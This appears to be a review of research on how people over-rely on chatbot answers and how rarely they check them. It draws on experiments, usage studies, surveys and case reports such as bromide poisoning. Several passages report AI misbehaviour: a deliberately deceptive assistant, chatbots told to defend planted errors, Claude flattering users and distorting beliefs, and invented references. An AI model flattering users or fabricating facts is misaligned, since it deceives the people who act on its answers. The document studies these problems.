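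Many participants could still have done better than follow the chatbot blindly. Adding two prices is enough to test the bat-and-ball answer and takes a few seconds. Participants who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer of the wrong answers, while those who said they trusted AI more followed more of them. Reasonable trust can explain why people opened the chatbot and leaned towards its answer, but it explains less well why they submitted an answer that simple arithmetic would have ruled out.

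In the video experiment, people had more reason to trust the deceptive assistant, because it had just been helpful for two rounds. Møller and colleagues attribute their result to trust built up in this way, followed by a failure. Similarly, the flight simulator study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people monitored a system less well when its performance had been steady. Reliance in the video experiment also grew with practice. Between the first round and the last, the number of people who asked the assistant without watching the relevant part rose by 15% for short videos and 17% for long ones.

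### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People who doubt an answer can admit that they don't know instead of giving one of their own. A parent with a feverish child, for example, might ring a pharmacist before measuring out a dose. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance.

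In five experiments with 3,132 people, researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details seldom mentioned online, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they did not know.

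In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using stored wrong answers. People without AI then declined 44% of the questions, and those with it declined 3%. In the later experiments, the researchers also paid people for accuracy and counted right answers.

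| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b (stored answers) | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment for accuracy | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
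| 4, payment with reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much like the AI summaries above search results. People were just as reluctant to say "I don't know" as when they had to ask for the answer.

With AI, people answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers that would have been correct. They also judged their own accuracy less well. In the second experiment, unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so the group's confidence closely matched its accuracy. Those with AI rated their confidence at 76 on average and got 10% right.

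Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the change, because the AI was usually wrong. Their results show that relying on the AI was harmful here, but not that it was unreasonable, because participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. The newer models GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were frequently right on five of the six questions. The only question all three failed was which vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Someone used to models like these would have had good reason to expect a right answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

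### Time pressure, payment and feedback

Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. On one puzzle, placed at random, people had no chatbot, and the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But the limit did not make people more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. They followed 72.3% of them with the limit and 74.6% without it.

The time limit did leave people less able to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Across all three experiments, participants who consulted a chatbot that was wrong rejected its answer and solved the puzzle themselves 19.7% of the time, but only 6.2% of the time under time pressure. Correct chatbot answers were especially useful to people in a hurry. Participants under time pressure who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles on which it was right. Someone in a hurry,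 such as a parent at two in the morning, may therefore gain more from a good answer than someone with time to think, but be less likely to recover from a bad one.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also followed more of its right answers (92.2% versus 87.6%), so payment and feedback made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

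| Puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People who received payment and feedback still followed more than half of the wrong answers they read. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% without it. Shaw and Nave always gave payment and feedback together, so their experiment cannot show which of the two helped. This matters because a user at home may care a great deal about being right but seldom finds out soon afterwards whether an answer was wrong.

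Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without feedback. Participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. With payment, they asked the AI less often (about 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in the second experiment) and got more questions right. In the two experiments that reminded them of the payment before every question, they also declined to answer slightly more often with payment than without it. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken this effect of payment on declining to answer, but found no sign that it did.

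Under these rules, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above one half. In the third experiment, paid participants without AI lost about half a cent per question on average, while those with AI lost about six cents. The small payments made people somewhat more careful, but on average they would still have earned more by leaving every question blank.

### Who checks, and whether it helps

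Most of these experiments reveal little about whether people check chatbot answers. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone consulted another source. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) made checking easy and recorded it. Their 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions. They saw, beside each question, an answer with links from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 and a button that opened Google's results for the question. The chatbot got three questions right and three wrong. A browser extension logged every page the participants visited.

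One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in northern India, but the chatbot's answer was a mosquito.

Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and only 54 did so for some. Whether someone checked depended heavily on the person and hardly at all on the question. People were no more likely to look up a wrong answer than a right one. Treating the questions alike made some sense here because all six carried the same small reward. It would be a poor habit for someone who asks a chatbot about both museum hours and medicine, because a wrong answer about medicine can do more harm.

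People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary websites, but more likely to send the chatbot further messages. Their answers were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it." But the researchers measured trust after the questions, so some people may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot making mistakes.

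Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer whether or not it was right. This helped them avoid wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones, and it slightly lowered their overall accuracy. Familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" did not predict who would check the chatbot's answers, but it did predict better accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because people who knew the terms were better at judging what they found.

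Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. Half of the participants saw neutral answers, and the others saw the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. The warm tone did not affect whether people checked the answers, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong one.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth encourages overreliance without people noticing. However, warmth raised the odds of agreeing with right answers nearly as much as with wrong ones. The effect for wrong answers narrowly reached statistical significance, and the effect for right answers narrowly missed it. The data are therefore compatible with a warm tone making people more likely to agree in general. Warmth did not significantly change how often people were right in either case.

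Participants who visited more AI tools, such as another chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, were more accurate overall, but those who visited more ordinary websites were not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that AI tools can combine several sources, whereas people who search the web may settle for the first page that agrees with the chatbot.

The choice of questions probably put web search at a disadvantage. The researchers wrote five of the six themselves, looking for topics where sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results. Someone who searched could easily find a page that repeated the chatbot's mistake. One question asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. Yazan and colleagues count 2009 as correct, but say that 2000 would be right under slightly different wording.

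Participants who tended to seek a second AI opinion did better in general, possibly because they are more skilled at finding information. But when the researchers compared each person's own answers, participants were no more accurate on the questions for which they had visited more AI tools than usual. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that asking a second chatbot would make a particular person more accurate.

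Participants in the video experiment checked answers less often than those in Yazan's. When the assistant was helpful, 7.9% of participants with short videos and 9.9% with long ones asked it and then watched the part containing the answer. When it gave false answers, these shares rose to 15.7% and 13.8%. Using the assistant also saved less time, and none for short videos, so some people evidently became suspicious and checked the video themselves.

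### Signs of overreliance in how people work

Liu, Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance that would be visible before a person submits an answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), they recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people from two universities. Participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarized a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task and could use a chatbot based on GPT-4.

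The researchers planted 11 errors in the summary and 20 in the travel advice, and told the chatbot to defend them if anyone objected. They scored overreliance on these two tasks by counting the errors that remained in people's finished work. On the ranking task, they compared how well each person did with and without the chatbot. Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and the researchers picked out groups in which scores were unusually high or low.

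When planning the trip, people with high scores copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low scores did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. They also tended to read the task closely at the start. On the ranking task, they read the chatbot's reply and then ranked the items themselves, whereas people with high scores went back to the reply for each item. When summarizing the article, people with high scores scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while those with low scores changed individual words and sentences.

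Nine people with high scores on the ranking task showed the fifth pattern. They paused for a long time and then typed, deleted and retyped questions to the chatbot, apparently because they doubted its ranking. One question was "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant described discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". These people had noticed a possible problem but checked it with the chatbot that had made the error, when a web search or a moment's independent reasoning would have been a better test.

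Some of these patterns are weaker evidence about people's thinking than they appear. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs containing planted errors will almost inevitably hand in more of them, so frequent pasting is partly another measure of the same outcome. Tight deadlines, low motivation or unfamiliarity with the subject could also produce these habits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these alternatives and say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

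### When the right answer gets lost

People can also reach a wrong answer with a chatbot without relying on it too much. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do. Some could use one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever source they preferred.

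Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The model scored 94.9% alone, but participants using it scored 34.5%. Bean and colleagues trace this gap to the conversations, in which participants often left out information the model needed and the replies often mixed good suggestions with poor ones. Overreliance cannot account for the gap, because participants who passed on every detail and accepted everything the model told them would have scored about as well as the model did alone.

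A participant in these conversations who reads the right condition in a reply but leaves it out of their answer shows underreliance. One who forgets to mention a stiff neck and accepts a harmless diagnosis shows overreliance, which is defined as accepting a wrong answer. But telling this person to be more skeptical might not help much, because the reply could be sensible for the symptoms they described. They would benefit more from a chatbot that asked about the neck, or from a list of danger signs like the one in NICE's fever guidance.

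Overreliance could have played a larger part in participants' choice of what to do. Even when given all the facts, the models chose the wrong course of action in nearly 44% of cases, so a participant who described everything and followed the advice would still often have made the wrong choice. The overall scores do not separate these cases from failures of communication.

The three Oxford models are several generations old. Newer models may recommend the right course of action more often and ask better questions, but a high score on complete case descriptions would not be enough evidence of this. The Oxford models scored well at identifying conditions from such descriptions, but their scores did not predict how well people would do when using them.

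### From the laboratory to a private chat

None of these experiments used a chatbot that made mistakes about as often as current ones do on easy questions. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on half of the puzzles, and Yazan's was wrong on half of the questions. The AI in the film experiments was wrong nearly all the time, and the deceptive video assistant went from helpful to almost always wrong. People may therefore follow wrong answers at different rates in everyday use.

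If a chatbot answered 3% of questions wrongly and people followed 80% of those wrong answers, they would accept 2.4 wrong answers per hundred questions. But the 80% comes from an experiment in which errors were common. The research on rare targets and complacency suggests that people might follow a larger share of errors when errors are rare. They might also follow a smaller share, because experimenters choose plausible errors, while some of a chatbot's natural mistakes are easy to spot, such as a drug dose in kilograms.

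The stakes were also very low. In Yazan's experiment, a right answer earned 10p. A participant who always followed the chatbot would be right half of the time, so even a perfect check was worth only 5p on average, or about 14 seconds of work at the study's pay rate of £12.50 an hour. By the cost-benefit rule, hardly anyone should have opened a website, yet 82 people did so for every question. They may have been curious, or have felt that the researchers expected it. The 63 who never opened one were not necessarily careless, and some of them might readily check the dose of a medicine.

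The Oxford trial dealt with more serious subjects, but its participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache can notice a new symptom during the conversation, and has much more reason to mention it. Fear or pain could also make them worse at describing their symptoms and judging the reply.

Many participants in these experiments came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. They have reason to finish quickly, but also to look conscientious. Møller and colleagues suspect that they are also more comfortable with technology than most people. In Yazan's experiment, most people who started the survey left after reading about the browser extension, which narrowed the group further. Those who stayed knew that the researchers could see which pages they opened, and this may have encouraged some to check the answers.

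Participants might also have trusted a chatbot more because researchers had supplied it for the task. Møller and colleagues truthfully introduced theirs as a tool that had analyzed the videos, which gave people little reason to expect false answers. Nearly all of the experiments took place in a single sitting, too short for anyone to learn which kinds of questions a chatbot tends to get wrong.

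## Usage records and surveys on how often people check

In the experiments, researchers chose the questions and planted most of the errors. In everyday use, people ask their own questions and have their own reasons to care about the answers. Chatbot companies can analyze these conversations, and pollsters can ask people about their habits. But companies and pollsters rarely know whether a particular answer was right, so they can learn more about how often people check than about how often people accept mistakes.

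### Checking inside the chat

Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, studied 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for its *AI Fluency Index*. It used a Claude model to identify which of 11 behaviors that the company associates with skilled use appeared in each conversation. Three of these behaviors involve evaluating an answer: checking facts, pointing out missing context and asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

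In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced a finished piece of work, such as a document or a program. Users gave fuller instructions in these conversations, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than in the others. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

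People may check a document less closely because it looks finished. Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, and that users may test the work elsewhere, perhaps by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague. It acknowledges that it cannot see checks people make outside the chat or in their heads.

Most verification happens outside the chat. A parent who reads the packet leaflet or rings a pharmacist leaves no trace in the conversation unless they mention it later. The index also counts asking Claude to explain its reasoning as evaluation, but this is not verification. The drop of 3.1 points therefore does not show that people verified less.

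In 85.7% of the conversations in the index, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. Anthropic advises people to treat a first answer as a starting point, and these users were 5.6 times as likely as other users to question Claude's reasoning. But a longer conversation also gives people more chances to question it, and someone who has noticed a mistake has a reason to continue. The index also covers only conversations with several exchanges, so it would leave out a parent who asked one question about a medicine and measured out the dose from the reply.

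*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) summarizes a Stanford University study of about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. In more than half, people delegated work that affected others or was hard to undo. They were most likely to do so when seeking professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. They usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word, which suggests they paid some attention to it. However, people can adapt an answer without checking it, as when a tenant rewords a letter to a landlord but leaves in a wrong notice period.

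The Stanford team saw only categories and counts, because Claude read the conversations for them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will choose a category even when a conversation contains little evidence for one. For example, if asked about a user's attitude to running, Claude might infer a dislike of exercise from a request for book recommendations. Counting checks with this method would be difficult for the same reason, since a user who stops replying after an answer may have gone to verify it or may simply have believed it.

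### Signs that users believed something false

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. Among other things, they measured "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs. They rated the risk severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, which happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

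The researchers also looked for signs that a user had adopted a false belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. They looked in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing this figure by the 0.076% for severe distortions would not give the share of severe distortions that led to a false belief.

Sharma and colleagues say their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may never return to the chat to say so. The figures also cover only a small part of overreliance, so the 0.048% is not an estimate of how often people accept wrong answers. The most common problem was Claude flattering users by agreeing with what they already believed, often about what another person was thinking. Invented facts were less common. If Claude gave a parent the wrong interval between doses and the parent followed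 it without comment, the conversation would probably look like any other helpful exchange.

The averages also combine subjects with very different rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health and wellness, had a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Newer models may at least flatter users less. Anthropic found half as much flattery in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6 when people asked for guidance on relationships.

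In a separate set of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relied on such ratings to find bad answers would miss many that users had believed.

### Students who ignored right answers

Quiz questions have known answers, so mistakes are much easier to identify. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, analyzed 315 conversations that 182 university students had with ChatGPT-4 in autumn 2023. The students were taking science, mathematics, economics and public health courses. They normally worked through problems with more experienced students, whom the researchers replaced with the chatbot for half an hour. Teaching assistants graded the students' answers, and the researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to assess whether ChatGPT had been right, whether its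 reply was relevant and whether the student had followed it.

| ChatGPT's advice | Followed, student right | Followed, student wrong | Ignored, student right | Ignored, student wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Right but irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

In 46 conversations, students ignored correct, relevant advice and then got the question wrong. They followed wrong advice and got the question wrong in only 13. Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not rely on ChatGPT too much at the time.

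Students followed 54% of ChatGPT's wrong advice and ignored 38% of its right and relevant advice. Underreliance still did more damage in total, because ChatGPT gave right and relevant advice in 212 conversations and wrong advice in only 56.

Following correct advice helped surprisingly little. Students who followed it got 50% of the questions right, compared with 43% for those who ignored it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that students had too little time to digest the advice properly. In one example, ChatGPT gave the right formula relating heat to entropy, but the student divided by 20 instead of 293. Checking ChatGPT's reply would not have helped this student, though checking their own work might have.

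Students who followed wrong advice were right more often than those who ignored it (17 of 30, compared with 9 of 26). These numbers are small, and some of the "wrong" advice was partly right. The researchers counted a reply as wrong if it contradicted itself, as when ChatGPT gave two results for one calculation and the second was correct. GPT-4o's labels also disagreed with those of human experts in up to 15% of test cases.

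When the study was done, many students had little experience with ChatGPT, and nearly half of them consulted it on only one question. They were also used to getting help from people they knew and trusted. Someone who has had three more years of mostly good answers from ChatGPT may be much less inclined to ignore what it says.

### Clicks on the sources

Opening a linked source is one of the easiest ways to start checking an answer. The best available counts of how often people do this are for Google's AI summaries, which appear above ordinary search results and cite web pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025, when they visited a page with an AI summary, they clicked a source in the summary 1% of the time.

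Google users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was a summary (26% versus 16%). The summary may have satisfied them, but it doesn't explain the whole gap in clicks, because summaries appear more often for some kinds of search than for others. Google produced one for 53% of searches of ten words or more and only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website, while someone who types a full question may want only a fact.

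The 1% figure probably misses some clicks. Pew Research Center's analysts reran each search in April and recorded no more than three sources per summary, so they would have missed a click on a fourth source or on a page that Google cited in March but not in April. Pew also tracked only particular devices, so it could not record checks made on another phone or offline, such as by reading a medicine packet. Even if the true rate were several times higher, clicking would still be rare.

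A low rate of checking may be reasonable. Suppose that opening a source and finding the relevant sentence takes a minute, which costs 25p at £15 an hour. If 4% of summaries are wrong and checking would catch 70% of the errors, it is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about £9. In many everyday searches, an error would cost less than that. An error about a child's medicine would cost more, but the 1% figure combines searches on all subjects.

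Opening a source also doesn't mean that someone checked the summary against it. Some people who clicked probably had no doubts about the summary and wanted to read more about the subject. Others may have seen that the page was on the right topic and gone no further.

### What people say

Surveys can include checks that browsing records miss, if people remember them and answer honestly. But the most representative surveys focus on who uses chatbots and what for. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily. Six in ten read AI search summaries, and another one in ten were not sure whether they had.

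About one in five adults, or roughly four in ten chatbot users, were extremely or very confident in their ability to use a chatbot. Their confidence may reflect skill at getting useful replies more than skill at spotting wrong ones. Three in ten adults said that chatbots helped keep them informed, and only 5% said the opposite. People who have never noticed an error would naturally say that chatbots keep them informed, whether or not the chatbots had made any errors.

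Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, asking about eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot. For at least one of these reasons, 34% of adults used one. A quarter used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

In the February survey, no more than a quarter of adults had said they used chatbots for medical advice. The difference in wording probably matters more than any growth in use over the four months. Someone who looked up a lab result might not think of that as seeking medical advice, but would recognize it in a list of eight reasons. Answers about checking are also likely to depend on wording, since people may disagree about whether a glance at a second website counts as a check.

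Kikuchi and colleagues report that 47% of people who used chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% found it somewhat helpful and 5% did not find it helpful, but they do not report how many checked it. Users can judge whether an answer was quick, cheap and easy to understand, but they often cannot judge whether it was right. In the video experiment by Møller and colleagues, people who received false answers were just as confident as everyone else. A survey by the Oxford Internet Institute found that 67% of respondents trusted language models for health information, though people can trust a source and still check it.

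The most detailed figures on checking come from companies with a commercial interest. *AI chatbots* (2026), from the security software company F-Secure, reports the company's April 2026 survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain. Of the chatbot users, 89.5% said that checking answers was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 29.9% said they checked regularly, while 34.6% said they checked sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never.

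The most common reason for not checking, given by 37.5% of users, was the lack of a reliable source to check against, while 34.4% said the answer already looked good enough. Fewer cited lack of time (19.2%) or not knowing how to check (15.4%). People who did check mostly searched online (76.8%) or relied on what they already knew (53.5%), and one in five asked the same chatbot again.

F-Secure has an interest in showing that chatbot users need protection, and its description of its methods omits how it recruited respondents. It also describes the 35.5% inconsistently, in one place as people who rarely or never check answers in general and in another as people who rarely or never check answers that sound confident. If the question was about confident answers, the same people may check hesitant ones more often.

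The survey responses are also hard to reconcile with each other. Only 30.9% of users said they had ever relied on an answer without checking it, but 35.5% said they rarely or never checked answers and another 34.6% said they checked only sometimes. Some people may have read unchecked answers without acting on them. Others may find it easier to admit to a general habit than to a specific lapse.

A survey by ChatOn, a chatbot developer, is more reassuring. BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources* reports that 39% of respondents had looked up AI-generated information on Google or elsewhere, and 48% had asked follow-up questions to check answers. The headline describes a rising trend, but the article reports only one survey and gives no earlier figure or sample size. ChatOn has a commercial reason to present chatbot users as sensible, much as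 F-Secure has one to present them as at risk.

### Why skilled checkers skip checks

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers use chatbots for their own work. The participants came from fields ranging from law to psychology, and checking sources is part of their job. Each spent half an hour on a task they had already planned, such as finding papers or understanding a method, and talked through what they were doing. They did not know until afterwards that the study was about verification.

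Nine of the researchers said they did not trust language models but used them because they were useful. Six put off checking information until they needed it for a thesis, a paper or a dataset. Waiting saves effort, since much of what researchers read never ends up in their work. But an idea can shape their thinking before they write it down, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the moment for checking may never come.

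Six participants noticed inaccuracies but ignored them. One saw that the chatbot's summary of a paper named the wrong version of a model, but decided that the error didn't matter for the task. The same participant checked a claim about where a dataset came from, because the dataset was central to the work. This selective checking is roughly what the cost-benefit rule recommends.

When participants asked for a summary of a paper they knew, they noticed discrepancies and went back to the original. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, although they were less able to spot mistakes in them. Participants could also stop checking too early after one good result. One participant confirmed that a quotation was genuine, and then accepted the next two without looking them up.

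Even determined checks could fail. One participant asked three times for sources and received invented references in a convincing academic format, along with the same two links each time. Others followed links to missing or unrelated pages. Some searched a paper for a claim but could not find it because the chatbot had reworded it. One trusted a research tool that wrongly labeled a paper a systematic review, and rejected the paper because they did not want that type of source.

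Many replies began by restating the question, which made them seem relevant even when the rest drifted off topic. The cited papers also seemed relevant from their titles, but their contents did not support the claim. Participants discovered this only by opening the papers, and some first reread their own questions, assuming the mistake was theirs.

Most participants used ChatGPT-4o, which is now several generations old, and newer models may invent fewer references. The study is also too small to show how common these habits are. Visani Scozzi and colleagues add that participants left most of their quick decisions not to check unspoken, even while thinking aloud. Someone filling in a survey months later is even less likely to remember them.

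### Comparing stated and observed checking

F-Secure reports that about 30% of chatbot users say they check answers regularly. Pew Research Center found that people clicked a cited source on 1% of visits. F-Secure counted people and Pew counted visits, so the two figures do not show that people exaggerate thirtyfold. Suppose that those who check "regularly" verify one answer in four, those who check "sometimes" verify one in twenty, and everyone else verifies none. If they all ask equally often and describe their habits truthfully, they check about 9% of answers.

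People who ask more questions may check a smaller share of the answers. F-Secure found that 44.1% of weekly users did not question an answer further if it sounded right, compared with 58.1% of those who used chatbots several times a day. If one person asks two questions a week and checks both answers, and another asks 50 and checks five, the average of their checking rates is 55%, but they check only 13% of all the answers they receive. A survey that weights each person equally will therefore make checking look more common than it is.

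| Source | Result | Why actual checking may be more common | Why actual checking may be less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | People clicked a cited source on 1% of visits | People can check on another device, on paper or with another person, and the analysts missed some clicks | Some people click out of interest, and participants knew about the tracking |
| Anthropic | Users were 3.7 points less likely to check facts when Claude produced finished work | Users can test the work outside the chat | Single-question chats are left out, and some users check only by asking Claude |
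| F-Secure | 29.9% of users said they check regularly | The question may have covered only answers that sounded confident | People want to appear careful, and some count asking the same chatbot again |
| BetaNews, on ChatOn's survey | 39% of respondents said they had looked answers up | Checking against a packet or with a person may not come to mind | One remembered search may be enough for a yes |

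Survey respondents probably have a strong wish to appear careful, since nine in ten of F-Secure's regarded checking as their own job. This may lead them to overstate how often they check. Memory may inflate the reported figure further, because people remember a check that exposed a mistake more easily than the many answers they believed without checking. Being observed can also lead people to check more, as it may have done in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

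The 1% figure therefore probably understates how often people check, and the 30% figure does not measure the share of answers they check. Together the figures suggest that people verify a minority of the answers they read, perhaps a small one. They do not show whether people check the answers that matter most. F-Secure asserts that people check no more carefully when the subject is sensitive, but it publishes no checking rates by subject. The academics whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed took more care over information that would appear in their published work. A parent may take similar care over a dose of ibuprofen, but none of these surveys asked people what they did before they last acted on a medical answer.

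## Reported cases of harm from unchecked answers

Surveys and usage records seldom show what happened after someone acted on a wrong answer. Case reports begin when a doctor, a sheriff or a judge notices that something has gone wrong and traces it back to a chatbot. One case is enough to prove that a kind of harm is possible, and it can show the steps that led to the harm, but not how often it occurs. Case reports also rarely show what the person would have done without a chatbot.

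### Sodium bromide in place of table salt

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he feared that his neighbour was poisoning him. His doctors reported the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. He did not at first report taking any medicines or supplements. A blood test gave a falsely high chloride reading, which can happen with the usual laboratory method when the blood contains a lot of bromide, a related substance. After consulting a poison control service, the doctors concluded that bromism, or bromide poisoning, was the most likely cause. Bromism was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide, but most doctors today will never see a case.

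Within a day the man was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital detained him. As he recovered, he explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised that all the advice he could find concerned the sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out the chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable when doctors saw him two weeks later.

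The doctors never saw the conversation. They guessed from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and wrote that they would never know for certain what answer he had received. The man recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, and the doctors thought the reply had probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer also included bromide. It contained a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

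The test shows that ChatGPT could produce such an answer, though the man may have received a different one. If he asked about food and ChatGPT recommended bromide, this was a case of overreliance. If he asked a general chemistry question, the answer may have been right, but ChatGPT did not know he meant to eat the bromide. Participants in the Oxford medical trial had a similar problem when they left out symptoms. Checking the chemistry answer might not have protected him, because a textbook would have confirmed it. He needed to look up whether sodium bromide was safe to eat.

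Retellings of the story tend to omit this uncertainty. The Jerusalem Post, for example, reports as fact that ChatGPT suggested the swap without a specific health warning, but the evidence that the warning was missing comes from the doctors' own test.

It is also hard to say what the man would have done without ChatGPT. He said the idea of removing chloride was his own, and a web search for chloride substitutes might also have led him to sodium bromide. Other people have developed bromism in recent years from dietary supplements, sedatives and too much of a cough medicine. A conversation with a doctor or dietitian would probably have ended differently. His doctors considered it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute.

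### A night on Mount Shasta

On Saturday, August 29, 2026, three inexperienced hikers camped at 8,400 feet on Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot volcano in northern California. CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta* summarizes the Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office press release on what happened next. The men left for the summit with daypacks at 3 a.m. on Sunday and reached it at 7 p.m., seven hours after the turnaround time that the authorities advise. An hour into their descent in the dark, they phoned the sheriff's dispatchers for directions, but they later strayed into a steep canyon called Mud Creek. One of them injured his knee in a fall, and they spent the night there until rangers reached them on Monday morning.

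The men told a deputy that they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for information about the route and what to pack. The sheriff's office called this a "critical misstep" because Gemini had advised them to take far less food and water than they needed, "especially when their planned 8 hour ascent became a multi-day ordeal."

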